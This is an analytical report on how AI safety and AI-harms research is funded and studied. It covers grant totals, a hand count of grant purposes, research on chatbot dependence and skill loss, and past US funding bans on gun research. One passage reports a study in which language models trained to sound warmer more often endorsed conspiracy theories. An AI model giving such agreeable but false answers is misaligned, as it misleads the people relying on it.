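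Coefficient Giving lists the grants made by each of its funds. The Navigating Transformative AI Fund's list for 2025 has 189 grants worth $324.3 million, an average of $1.7 million each. Manifund also counts a separate fund for opportunities in global catastrophic risk, which lists another 43 grants worth $85.0 million.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round recommended $63.13 million in 115 grants. Evaluators on the Freedom Track accounted for $31.22 million of this, those on the Main Track for $13.49 million and those on the Fairness Track for $8.02 million. The remaining $10.40 million came from a simulated evaluator that averages the real evaluators' judgments. Jaan Tallinn is funding $34.10 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, one of the two main donors behind Coefficient, is funding $29.03 million.

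The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $8 million in first grants from Humanity AI, made up of ten grants of $500,000 and one of $3 million. The announcement refers to 12 organisations, apparently because the largest grant has a lead organisation and a partner. The coalition chose these recipients by invitation and reserved another $10 million for its open call, which closed on 21 October 2026, according to Granted's *Humanity AI Initiative 2026 Open Call for People-Centered AI Grants* (2026). Applications go through two phases of review, and no list of winners is public yet. Few of the winners will be pure research projects, since Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) excludes work that is "primarily about research" unless it also advances community leadership and action.

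| List | Period | Grants | Total | What the total counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, Navigating Transformative AI Fund | 2025 | 189 | $324.3 million | Published grants |
| Coefficient Giving, catastrophic-risk opportunities fund | 2025 | 43 | $85.0 million | Published grants |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2025 | 88 | $34.33 million | Recommendations, some conditional |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, main round | 2026 | 115 | $63.13 million | Recommendations, still subject to change |
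| Humanity AI, first grants | 2026 | 11 | $8 million | Awards |
| OpenAI Foundation, People-First AI Fund | 2026 | 163 | $50 million | Unrestricted awards |

Coefficient's AI fund lists about 40 times as much for 2025 as Humanity AI has awarded so far, but this figure doesn't measure the ratio of catastrophic-risk funding to near-term funding. Humanity AI has only just started spending and, according to Granted, has committed $500 million over five years. Its member foundations also make their own grants. Nobody has shown that all of Coefficient's 189 grants deal with catastrophe, or that all of Humanity AI's 11 deal with present harms.

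### How definitions change a total

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a writer critical of the AI safety movement, has mapped $2.879 billion of its funding. Trace's total is almost the same, but the two totals could include quite different grants. A critic who wants to show how far the movement's influence extends has good reason to include a student society, a conference centre or a fellowship for journalists, all of which someone measuring only research funding would leave out.

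A bigger problem with using either figure to look for a shortage is that both are totals for AI safety, so they may leave out an organisation that studies discrimination by hiring software. If Humanity AI's grants were missing, for example, adding them would raise the recorded spending on AI harms even though no donor had spent more.

Even one funder's spending in one year can have several totals. For 2025, Coefficient's AI fund lists $324.3 million, and the two funds together list $409.3 million. In September 2026, Coefficient said it had committed $351 million that year to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. That is more than the AI fund's total, even though Coefficient's description of the $351 million doesn't mention policy work.

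This is easier to see in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, because the fund published an unusually detailed breakdown. Six evaluators worked on the Main Track and three on each of the other two. For each application, an evaluator specified how much good each additional dollar would do. Tallinn, the only donor that year, specified how far he wanted to defer to each evaluator as the amounts grew. Software then simulated many ways of dividing the money, and Tallinn could adjust the result.

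A single grant can come from several tracks at once. FAR AI, an AI safety research organisation, received recommendations of $63,000 from the Main Track, $10,000 from Freedom, $170,000 from Fairness and $676,000 from the simulated evaluator. Fairness accounts for 18% of that total, but this doesn't necessarily mean that 18% of FAR AI's work is fairness research.

The table shows how much the total for this one round depends on what is counted. The AI figure comes from *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), an independent classification of the grants. The other figures come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* or are sums of its figures.

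| What counts | Total |
|---|---|
| All recommendations | $34.33 million |
| All money the fund expected to distribute | $34.92 million |
| AI work only | About $29 million |
| Recommendations that don't depend on other donors giving too | $24.62 million |
| Recommendations to applicants who asked for consideration on fairness | $14.31 million |
| Recommendations by Fairness Track evaluators | $1.80 million |

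This fund's spending on fairness can reasonably be counted as $1.80 million or $14.31 million, which is eight times as much. Neither figure is a good measure of its spending on near-term harms. The fund warned that evaluators had crossed track boundaries so often that the distinctions between tracks meant less.

The Freedom Track's largest recommendation, $1,561,000, was for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is best known for warning that superintelligence could kill everyone. The Fairness Track's largest was $318,000 for the Centre for the Governance of AI. Only three of the 88 grants came entirely from Fairness Track evaluators. They went to the AI & Democracy Foundation, a responsible AI laboratory at Cornell University, and a collaboration run by the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative.

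Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who proposed the accumulative hypothesis, was one of the three Fairness Track evaluators, so at least one person with influence over the money took slow routes to catastrophe seriously. That year the track recommended less than the $2 million to $4 million the fund had planned for it. The amount also depended on Tallinn's willingness to defer to the evaluators, so we can't infer from it whether they saw too few good proposals.

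In 2026 the Fairness Track recommended $8.02 million, more than four times the earlier amount, while the total for the whole round less than doubled. Moskovitz had joined as a second donor, and different people may have applied, but the fund kept the same three tracks. Anyone who compares funding before and after a change in an eligibility rule would need to allow for swings of this size.

### A hand count of 99 grants

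A small count of grants can show how much their published purposes reveal about intermediate harms. It covers all 88 grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round and all 11 of Humanity AI's first grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund warned that its list might not include every recommendation, but the 88 amounts add up to the announced $34.33 million, apart from rounding. The count excludes Coefficient's lists and the 2026 recommendations.

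The rule classifies each grant by its stated purpose alone. A grant counts as near-term if its purpose mentions damage that AI does now, or something it may already be damaging, such as jobs or civil rights. It counts as catastrophic if the purpose mentions damage on the scale of a society or of humanity. It counts as intermediate if the purpose mentions harm that grows, spreads or builds up, or the gradual weakening of an institution or an ability. Every other grant goes under "cannot tell". The words "AI safety" aren't enough to classify a grant, because people use them for anything from a chatbot's effect on teenagers to human extinction.

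Five of Humanity AI's grants are near-term by this rule. They went to the AI Now Institute, the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Center on Resilience & Digital Justice, Student Defense and TechEquity. The purposes of the other six are too general to classify. For example, the Council on Foreign Relations received $500,000 for analysis and discussion of "consequential AI issues", which doesn't identify a harm. Neither does the purpose of the $3 million grant, which is for a project led by the research organisation Data & Society on how communities can have a voice in directing AI.

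The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists the purpose of all 88 grants as "General support". For just under half of them, it adds only the name of a project, team or person. Under the rule, all 88 therefore count as "cannot tell".

A looser version of the rule, which also uses recipient and project names, moves three of the 88 grants to the catastrophic group: those to the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative's collaboration. The names don't show that the work is about AI, so even these three classifications are generous.

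| Category | Humanity AI, by purpose | Survival and Flourishing Fund, by purpose | Survival and Flourishing Fund, by purpose and name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-term | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Catastrophic | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cannot tell | 6 | 88 | 85 |
| Total | 11 | 88 | 88 |

Three cases were close to the line:

- The AI Now Institute's grant is for policy research on accountability for AI's "impacts on labor, climate and government". Damage to jobs and governments could certainly accumulate, but the purpose doesn't mention any build-up, so the grant counts as near-term.
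- The Center on Resilience & Digital Justice works on accountability for, and repair of, "extant and emerging" harms. An emerging harm is new and may be growing, but some new harms stay small. This grant also counts as near-term.
- The AI & Democracy Foundation is named after an institution that AI could gradually weaken. It could equally be using AI to help citizens deliberate, so its grant stays under "cannot tell".

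Under the looser rule, 0 of 8 grants are about intermediate harms when the "cannot tell" group is excluded. If all three borderline cases were intermediate, the share would be 3 of 9, or 33%. With the "cannot tell" group included, the share could be anywhere from 0 of 99 to 93 of 99, or 94%. The highest figure would require every unclear grant and every borderline case to be about intermediate harms.

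The top of the 0% to 94% range is not credible, because Manifund describes most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants as aimed at reducing existential risk from AI, and many of the recipients are well known in the field. The range is so wide because the published text for 91 of the 99 grants doesn't identify the kind of harm. It therefore can't support a claim that intermediate harms get little money, or that they get enough.

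Classifying the unclear grants by the recipients' reputations can put them in the wrong category. In 2025, the fund recommended $706,000 for the Alignment in Complex Systems Research Group. The word "alignment" would probably lead a reader to classify this grant under catastrophic risk from misaligned AI, but Jan Kulveit, the first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, leads the group. The grant may have paid for more work on accumulating harms or for none. To find out, a reader would have to go through the group's papers and budgets, then do the same for the other recipients.

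### No recipients in common

None of the 12 organisations in Humanity AI's first announcement, including the partner in the largest grant, appears among the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 86 recipients for 2025, two of which received two grants each. This comparison covers only one catastrophic-risk funder in one year, and a full one would also need Coefficient's lists.

With only 12 organisations to compare, finding no shared recipients is not strong evidence on its own that the two groups of funders support separate communities. If both groups had picked at random from the same pool of 1,800 organisations, roughly the number of recipients Trace lists, they would have had no recipients in common about 56% of the time. With a pool of 300, that chance falls to about 2%. The result is therefore surprising only if few organisations could have won money from both groups.

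Other differences between the funders could explain the gap. Humanity AI invited American organisations with an established public role. Many of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recipients are small research teams, and several are individuals who receive their grants through a charity. A four-person mathematics group and a national civil liberties organisation would rarely compete for the same grant, regardless of the funders' views on catastrophe.

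Different recipients may also do similar work, which a count of shared names would miss. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $783,000 for the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, and Humanity AI gave the Pulitzer Center $500,000 to help journalists report on AI. Either grant could pay for a long investigation into how people become dependent on chatbots.

Comparing organisations over several years would be a more useful test. If a group works on both discrimination and catastrophe but repeatedly wins grants from funders of only one of them, it would be worth checking which proposals it sent to each set of funders. One year's grant lists include too few such groups for this comparison.

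### Grants that are missing or appear late

Public records can leave out some of the largest grants. Manifund found that Coefficient's public database did not include its $160 million grant to an organisation called Resolution, although Coefficient had announced the grant in July 2026. The database also omitted a grant of more than $70 million over two years to the research group Redwood Research, and $10 million for a new institute under the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman. The three missing grants total at least $240 million, about as much as the $240.6 million that Coefficient's AI fund listed for 2026 up to that point.

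Sources also disagree about the size of the Redwood grant. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports $36 million. That would match Manifund's figure if it covered only one year of a two-year grant, but it may refer to a different award. Recording the two reports as separate grants could therefore overstate total funding by $36 million.

Records are missing for some of the funders most likely to support research on slow harms. The OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme covers AI's effects on young people. In June 2026 the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants from that programme, but by 1 November it hadn't published a list of recipients. EA Funds' Transformative AI Fund, which invites work beyond catastrophic risk, had no grants in its public database nearly three months after its launch.

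The GTR AI Safety Fund, whose subjects include AI's gradual effects on people, has €50 million to spend over three to seven years. Its parent foundation has made grants since 2023, to groups including Apollo Research and the AI Whistleblower Initiative. These grants predate the new fund, so they are weak evidence of what it will support. If anyone finds a large grant for something like the chatbot study, it may well be in one of these three records, and a count made now would not include it.

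Grant lists can also change after publication or appear late. The 2025 total for Coefficient's catastrophic-risk opportunities fund fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million in two weeks, apparently because staff changed the dates or categories of some grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 total fell by about $1.4 million in the two weeks after the announcement. The Future of Life Institute didn't publish its eight grants for 2025 until July 2026.

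The grants database of the Long-Term Future Fund, which the Transformative AI Fund replaced, shows $0.69 million for 2026, while a chart from the same organisation shows $1.52 million. Manifund noted that the database total had more than doubled in two weeks as staff added older grants. Researchers studying whether funding fell after a rule change could easily mistake this sort of recording delay for a real decline.

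### Recommendations, payments and double counting

A recommendation may not lead to a payment. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, $9.71 million, or 28% of the total, depended on recipients raising matching money from other donors. A payment can also exceed the final recommendation. The Secure AI Project received a quick grant of $520,000 before the round ended, but its final recommendation was $383,000.

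Ethan Ashkie, who heads the company that runs the fund's grant process, said that problems with the 2026 round delayed decisions and meant the company did not put through some grants its evaluators had recommended. The published list is therefore an incomplete record of what the evaluators thought worth funding.

Money that passes through several organisations can appear in grant records more than once. In 2025, Coefficient gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety and also makes grants. BlueDot had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million by 1 November 2026. Adding both funders' grants together could count up to $9.15 million twice, though probably less, because BlueDot has other donors.

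When the Long-Term Future Fund closed, it created a similar chain by putting about $2 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, a platform where donors share evaluators and split the cost of grants. That round's grants have now been decided, and Manifund had reported that the platform expected them to total about $45 million. Tallinn and Moskovitz are also donors there, so counting Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons as three independent sources would overstate how many donors are making the decisions.

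Counting grants can also be misleading, because it gives a BlueDot grant, which averages about $7,000, the same weight as Coefficient's $160 million for Resolution. Fifty $7,000 grants to read about slow harms for a month would make the subject look busy, but they would total only $350,000. If we add up the money instead, one very large grant can determine the result.

### Topics hidden by general support

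General support lets a recipient study a question no funder has listed, but outsiders can't see how it spent the money. The OpenAI Foundation gave 163 nonprofits unrestricted grants averaging about $307,000 and lets them choose whether to use AI. A local newspaper with such a grant might track fraud against its older readers for years, and the public record would show only a grant for community journalism.

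A restricted grant is easier to classify, but its title may still be misleading. Suppose a university receives $400,000 for "research on AI and employment". Under that title, the money could pay for a single survey of workers who lost their jobs, which would be research on a near-term harm, or for a model of how falling wages weaken the tax base over 20 years. To sort such grants reliably, a researcher would need the proposals, or at least a page of description for each.

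### Proposals that never became grants

Almost all public grant records omit rejected proposals. This is their most serious limitation for studying eligibility rules, because a rule that excludes slow harms takes effect before any grant is made.

One small programme, Manifund's grantmaking.ai, has published part of the missing information. It received 581 applications for a $1 million round that closed in July 2026. It screened out 143, reviewers endorsed 91, and 33 received money, so at least 58 endorsed projects got no money. That looks like an ordinary shortage of money, which could affect any subject whatever the eligibility rules.

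The published totals don't show the subjects of the 581 applications. If the project sorted them by subject, it could compare the share on intermediate harms among all applications, the 143 it screened out, the 91 that reviewers liked and the 33 winners. A sharp fall in that share at the screening step would suggest that the eligibility rule was responsible. If only two or three of the 581 proposals were on intermediate harms, the cause would have to be something that happened before researchers applied.

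## Are escalating and accumulating harms studied less than other AI harms?

Most grant records don't identify the harm being studied, but research papers usually do. Papers also cover work done without grants, such as studies by AI companies and government staff. Researchers have mapped parts of this literature in several ways, but none of the maps has a category for intermediate harms, so they provide only indirect evidence of how much those harms are studied.

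### Ethics papers and safety papers

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at major conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI ethics and safety. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety terms, such as "loss of control", or 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias". They then used a language model to remove papers whose main subject was something else. Of the remaining 6,442 papers, 44.6% matched only safety terms, 45.9% matched only ethics terms, and 9.5% matched both.

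The 9.5% does not measure the share of research on intermediate harms. A paper on how AI-written propaganda slowly weakens elections might match only "disinformation", an ethics term, and count as pure ethics. A paper on fair hiring software that mentions "validation", a safety term, would count as mixed. Neither list has a term for emotional dependence or loss of skill. Psychologists and doctors who study those subjects would also be more likely to publish in journals, which the study left out.

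Overall, 83.1% of collaborations join two authors from the same side. The same-side share is 73.5% for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors. These shares imply that for every 100 collaborations across the divide, there are about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, and 491 out of 591 is 83.1%. The overall figure therefore seems to cover only specialists, leaving out anyone whose papers matched terms from both lists. Such people make up 51% of the authors with at least two papers.

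The divide between safety and ethics researchers looks smaller on another of Roytburg and Miller's measures. Chains of up to five collaborations connected 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 23.6% of pairs of safety authors and 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors. By this measure, ethics researchers were no closer to each other than to safety researchers.

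Roytburg and Miller attribute the divide partly to "separate conferences, funding streams, and academic departments", but their analysis doesn't cover who paid for the papers. Differences between disciplines could produce the same pattern. Bristow and colleagues trace one community to research on algorithmic fairness and critical theory, and the other to problems in control theory. They point out that the two have often had little real contact. They also think both worry that design flaws will become harder to reverse, which would give both a reason to study harms that build up.

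### Technical faults and lists of risks

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers on AI safety and sorted them into eight types of risk. The most common type was noise and outliers, meaning errors caused by faulty or unusual data. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which included the papers that dealt directly with existential risk. So safety researchers have not neglected present systems in favour of extinction. But most of the eight types describe a technical fault, and harm can accumulate without one, as when a chatbot works as designed but its users gradually lose a skill.

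The review would also have missed most research on such effects. It excluded papers that covered a single application without offering broader lessons, and papers not clearly motivated by a need for safe algorithms. A study of doctors who lose skill by relying on AI could be excluded for either reason. The search ended on 1 November 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release.

Schmidt Sciences helped run the multi-agent call that excludes non-technical work, but it also paid for Kasirzadeh's part of this review. A funder's narrow call therefore doesn't always reflect everything it supports.

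*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) compiles AI risks that experts have listed in documents classifying such risks. Its March 2026 version covers 1,725 risks from 74 documents, sorted into 24 types. The table shows nine of these types.

| Type of risk | Share of documents that name it |
|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 60% |
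| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | 49% |
| Increased inequality and worse jobs | 44% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 37% |
| False or misleading information | 37% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 34% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 33% |
| Pollution of the information ecosystem | 16% |

Of the harms in the table, only pollution of the information ecosystem is unusually rare. The most familiar near-term harm and the most familiar catastrophic one appear most often, and several intermediate harms appear much less often. But the average document names only about 8 of the 24 types, or a third, so overreliance and loss of agency are about as common as a typical risk. AI with dangerous capabilities is plainly a catastrophic subject, yet it appears in only 26% of documents.

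A document can name a risk that no one has studied. Slattery and colleagues also excluded documents about a single category of risk, so a thorough review of chatbot dependence would not count. They recorded whether each risk arises before or after a system's release, but not whether it grows. They also could not capture how severe the risks are or how they interact, which matters a great deal for the accumulative hypothesis.

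The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by over 100 experts, is more useful for this question because it assesses the evidence itself. It identifies several gaps in research on how AI affects people's ability to think and choose for themselves: no agreed definition of autonomy, limited access to records of how people use AI, few studies that follow users over time, and no established methods for detecting effects on society as a whole. The report covers general-purpose AI and evidence published before December 2025, so it would miss newer research and research on simpler systems, such as welfare software.

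### Emotional dependence on chatbots

According to *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), much of the earlier work on AI companions looked at people's immediate emotional responses, such as whether talking to a chatbot made them lonelier. An October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* called the potential risks of companion apps "underexplored", even though some services reported tens of millions of active users. Researchers have since published longer studies, but their results are mixed.

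*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a randomised trial that assigned 183 people either to chat with an AI companion every day for 21 days or to play word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or on people's relationships with others. Four weeks after the study ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming. The random assignment makes this good evidence that three weeks of daily chatting does little harm on average. It doesn't rule out harm to a small minority, or effects that take a year to appear.

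In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented personas such as fictional characters and romantic partners. They surveyed 439 of these users again after an average of 12 months. Those who used chatbots more intensively at the start tended to use them more for companionship a year later, even after the researchers controlled for initial companionship use. All seven authors are at universities.

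Heavier use was also weakly associated with lower well-being. People whose initial use was one standard deviation above average, higher than roughly five in six users, had well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later, a difference associated with their continued use. Spending less time with other people in person seemed to explain most of this link. But Zhang and colleagues measured later chatbot use, time with others and later well-being all in the second survey. The same pattern would appear if people became unhappy, stopped seeing friends and then turned to a chatbot.

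It is harder to tell whether dependence grew. Among the 331 people who were still using chatbots, the share who described them in terms of companionship rose from 52% (173 people) to 66% (217). The other 108 had stopped using Character.AI. If they are counted as having no AI companion at the end, the final share is 49% (217 of 439). Dependence may therefore be deepening among those who stay, while the group as a whole changes little.

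Two surveys also can't show whether a change is speeding up. Suppose a person's dependence score rises from 10 to 14 over a year. A score of 13 at six months would suggest that the rise was levelling off, while 11 would suggest that it was accelerating. Researchers would need a third survey to tell which was happening, and so whether the harm will stay tolerable.

### Loss of skill and judgement

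Some of the most direct evidence of lost skill comes from a study of clinicians who used AI to help detect tumours. After three months, their ability to find tumours without it had fallen by about 6%, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The study measured a real skill before and after clinicians began using AI, and the decline could lead to deaths. But the study covered only one task over a short period.

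If a skill falls by 6% in three months and then loses 6% of what remains every quarter, 29% of it will be left after five years, compared with 94% if the first drop is a one-off adjustment. A three-month study would produce the same result in both cases. Researchers could distinguish them by testing people every few months, and by taking the AI away from some participants to see how quickly the skill returns.

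The other studies that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes are larger but less useful for measuring how harms grow over time. In one with 666 participants, people who used AI tools more heavily rated themselves lower on behaviours related to critical thinking. AI may weaken critical thinking, or people who already think less critically may prefer to use AI. In a randomised experiment, 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. The experiment shows how overreliance happens, but not whether people become more reliant with practice.

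Nobody has shown that such losses add up across a society. Some researchers argue that people with weaker judgement will be worse at overseeing AI in critical sectors, which would weaken institutions over time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls these wider effects highly speculative. To test the idea, researchers would need to measure the same skills in many workplaces and check whether the workplaces with the biggest declines also missed more of the AI's errors.

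### The quality of public information

Research on public information has a different weakness. It has produced plenty of evidence about individual pieces of bad content, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts the harms of AI-generated media among the risks with robust evidence. The report offers much less evidence on whether the information people rely on is getting worse overall.

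Slattery and colleagues' counts show a similar imbalance. The risk of false or misleading information appears in 37% of their documents, more than twice as many as mention pollution of the information ecosystem. A false answer is a single incident that someone can check. The broader risk is that people lose a shared sense of what is true, which may happen even if most of the answers they receive are accurate.

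Experiments have identified some ways AI could lower the quality of public information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories, but scored about as well as before on standard tests. In another study, people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted their own opinions towards the ones it suggested. AI can also improve public information, for example by making medicine easier to understand or helping people discuss divisive subjects constructively. The overall effect is therefore uncertain, and can't be determined by counting only the harmful cases.

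Measuring the overall trend would take a large, tedious study. Each year, a team would need to draw a random sample of the claims people had encountered and check whether they were true. If the share of false claims rose from 10% to 12%, a sample of 1,000 claims a year would be too small to distinguish the rise from chance. With 5,000 a year, the team could be fairly confident that the rise was real, but would still have to work out how much of the rise was due to AI.

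The three harms therefore have different gaps:

| Harm | Longest study described above | Measured growth? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional dependence | About 12 months | Between two points | Repeated surveys over several years |
| Loss of skill or judgement | Three months | Between two points | Long studies, and tests of recovery |
| Decline in public information | Experiments on models and single tasks | No | A measure for society as a whole |

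### Research by companies and governments

AI companies can study their users without applying for a grant. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI has reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. The report also says that 0.07%, or about 490,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Those numbers imply around 700 million weekly users, so 0.15% would be about a million people. At the more recent figure of 1.2 billion weekly users, the same rate would give 1.8 million, so the harm could affect many more people even if the rate stayed the same.

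A weekly percentage also doesn't measure how long anyone's attachment lasts. It could be the same million people every week of the year, who may have a serious, lasting problem. Or it could be a different million each week, which would be 52 million people over the year, most of whom had one bad week. OpenAI could find out by following accounts over time, but few outsiders can do that.

The Anthropic study of Claude conversations described earlier has a similar limit, because it followed conversations rather than people. Both companies have the data to study how problems grow, subject to privacy rules, but their published work mostly measures how common a problem is at a given time.

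*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) included only technical research on preventing large-scale misuse and accidents, and found 80 such papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 39%, was about better ways to use human feedback in training, and another 24% was about understanding what happens inside a model. Studies of lonely users would have been outside the review's scope, so their absence from the 80 papers isn't evidence that the companies ignored the topic.

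Delaney and colleagues offer a useful way to predict what companies will study, which is to ask whether the research would improve a company's reputation, help it follow regulations or make its product more useful. A study showing that a chatbot makes people lonelier would probably reduce sales, and it could help or hurt the company's reputation. Regulation may be the most reliable of the three incentives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and an accumulating harm is often all three.

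Britain's AI Security Institute is better placed to fill the gap because it works on AI companions and runs large studies of influence. But a large study doesn't necessarily follow people for long. An experiment in which 10,000 people each talk to a chatbot for ten minutes gives a precise estimate of the immediate effect, but no estimate of the effect after five years.

### Why so few studies run for years

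Restrictive funding rules are only one of several plausible reasons for the shortage of long studies. Companies hold most of the usage data, and outside researchers often can't get it. This lack of access matters most for measuring what people do, because people are poor at remembering how long they spent on an app. Researchers can sometimes work around it, as Zhang and colleagues did by surveying Character.AI users directly.

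Keeping participants may be just as difficult. Only 37% of Zhang and colleagues' original group answered the second survey. If the invented chatbot study started with 2,000 participants and kept 37% each year, it would have 14 left after five years. Dropout usually slows after the first round, and paying participants helps. If 80% stayed each year, 655 would remain. Retention depends largely on how much a team can spend on keeping in touch with participants, so what looks like a practical problem can be a shortage of money.

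Long studies also risk being out of date by the time they finish, because AI changes quickly. Zhang and colleagues collected their data between September 2024 and May 2026, and a finding about the chatbots of 2024 may not apply to those of 2026. This is a stronger objection to long studies of a particular model than to long studies of people. *How AI Companionship Develops* points out that AI companions are available at any hour for little or no money. If that is what makes people dependent, the results won't become obsolete when the model is replaced.

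Separating AI's effects from other causes is even harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes evidence that people with existing vulnerabilities tend to use AI more, so heavy users may do worse whatever the AI does. A 21-day randomised trial solves this problem, but few people would agree to avoid chatbots for five years, and those who did would be unusual. Researchers could instead use events outside their control, such as one school district banning AI companions a year before its neighbour.

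Career incentives probably matter too. Delaney and colleagues mention that research on the inner workings of models suits academia partly because it readily leads to published papers. A researcher on a three-year contract could finish a dozen three-month experiments but not a five-year study, so many would choose the experiments even with an unrestricted grant.

Employment is a useful comparison because job losses can also accumulate, and several funders name them as a priority. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes national studies in Denmark and the United States that found no effect of AI on overall employment, along with evidence of falling employment among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI. Economists could look for society-wide effects because governments were counting jobs long before ChatGPT, but no government has kept a comparable record of people's ability to check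 a claim. Even for employment, researchers still lack good data on who uses AI at work, despite funders' interest in the subject.

### Signs that would point to funding rules

To show that funding rules matter, researchers would need to compare subjects that face different rules but are otherwise alike. They could compare chatbot use by teenagers and adults, because OpenAI's 2025 call covered only teenagers. Companies hold the data on both groups, the models change equally fast for both, and researchers studying either group need the same kinds of publications. If by 2030 teenagers have been the subject of many long studies and adults of few, eligibility rules would be a likely reason. Greater public concern about children could also explain the difference, so researchers would need to check whether the extra studies came mainly from programmes with age limits.

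The National Science Foundation's 2025 rule on misinformation offers another test. If American teams went from starting 20 long studies of misinformation a year to starting 8, while European teams went from 20 to 18, the American total would have fallen by ten more. General cuts to American science could have the same effect, so the comparison should include a subject that the rule doesn't cover, such as voice-cloning fraud. If American research on fraud held steady while research on misinformation fell sharply, it would be hard to attribute the drop to careers or the pace of AI.

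A simpler check would be to randomly draw 50 recent studies on each of several harms and record how long each study lasted and who paid for it. If 2 of the 50 studies on chatbot dependence and 3 of the 50 on discrimination lasted more than a year, long studies would be rare for both subjects, and topic rules would be an unlikely cause. If the figures were 2 and 20, the next step would be to find out which funders paid for the 20 and whether those funders would have accepted a proposal on dependence.

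## What happened in other fields when funders excluded a subject?

The effect of a funding rule is easiest to measure when the rule starts or ends on a known date, because researchers can compare what scientists published before and after. Researchers can't do this for AI grants yet. Coefficient Giving's governance and health calls, for example, closed in 2026, so most of the papers they might have changed don't exist yet. But the US government restricted its funding of gun-injury research in 1996 and of human embryonic stem cell research in 2001, long enough ago to see what scientists did next.

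### Gun injuries after 1996

In 1996, Jay Dickey, a Republican congressman from Arkansas, added a condition to a US spending bill. The condition, known as the Dickey Amendment, barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, from using its money "to advocate or promote gun control". According to *Frozen Funding on Firearm Research*, Congress also cut the agency's budget by the exact amount that had gone to firearm injury research. People took the condition as a ban on research, though it wasn't one. By 2011, Congress had applied similar wording to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research.

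Federal money for research on gun violence was scarce. Stark and Shah (2017), in *Funding and Publication of Research on Gun Violence*, used the death rates of 30 leading causes of death to predict each cause's federal funding and number of papers. From 2004 to 2015, gun violence received $22 million, 1.6% of the predicted amount, and was the subject of 1,738 papers, 4.5% of the predicted number. The Trace (2024), a news site that covers gun violence, puts federal spending even lower, at under $500,000 a year from 2005 to 2015. The figures probably differ because some grants for research on suicide or alcohol cover guns only in passing.

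Stark and Shah's comparison can't show that the rule caused the shortage, because it covers only years when the rule was in force. Research on falls received even less money than research on gun violence, relative to the deaths each caused, although Congress had imposed no such rule on research into falls.

Evidence from before and after 1996 is more useful. *Temporal trend of research related to gun violence from 1981 to 2018* (Chien, Gakh and colleagues, 2020) measured American gun-violence papers as a share of all papers in the relevant disciplines and used a statistical method to find the years when the trend changed.

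| Years | Change in share per year | Federal funding at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1984–1996 | +17.8% | No restriction until 1996 |
| 1996–2002 | No clear change | CDC restricted |
| 2002–2011 | −8.4% | CDC restricted |
| 2011–2018 | +20.4% | Restriction extended to NIH, which nevertheless began to fund some studies |

Growth stopped in the year of the Dickey Amendment, as we would expect if the rule mattered. The later turning points fit less well. The share didn't start to fall until 2002, though by 2011 it had dropped by more than half. It then more than tripled by 2018, before Congress set aside any new money. Gun violence itself was also changing. American gun murders fell steeply in the 1990s, which may have made the subject seem less urgent, and the Sandy Hook school shooting in December 2012 made it seem more so.

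People also disagree about whether research declined. Everytown for Gun Safety's *New Study Finds 64 Percent Decrease in Gun Violence Research* (2016) announced a study that the campaign group had supported. Lott (2019), in *The Myth of the lack of Public Health Research on Firearms*, told Congress that the number of medical journal articles about guns had stayed roughly flat from 1996 to 2012. They can both be right, because Lott also reports that the number of medical articles on all subjects grew by 133% over that period, so a flat number of gun articles means a 57% fall in their share. Chien and colleagues likewise describe the study behind Everytown's announcement as finding that the number of articles levelled off while their share fell.

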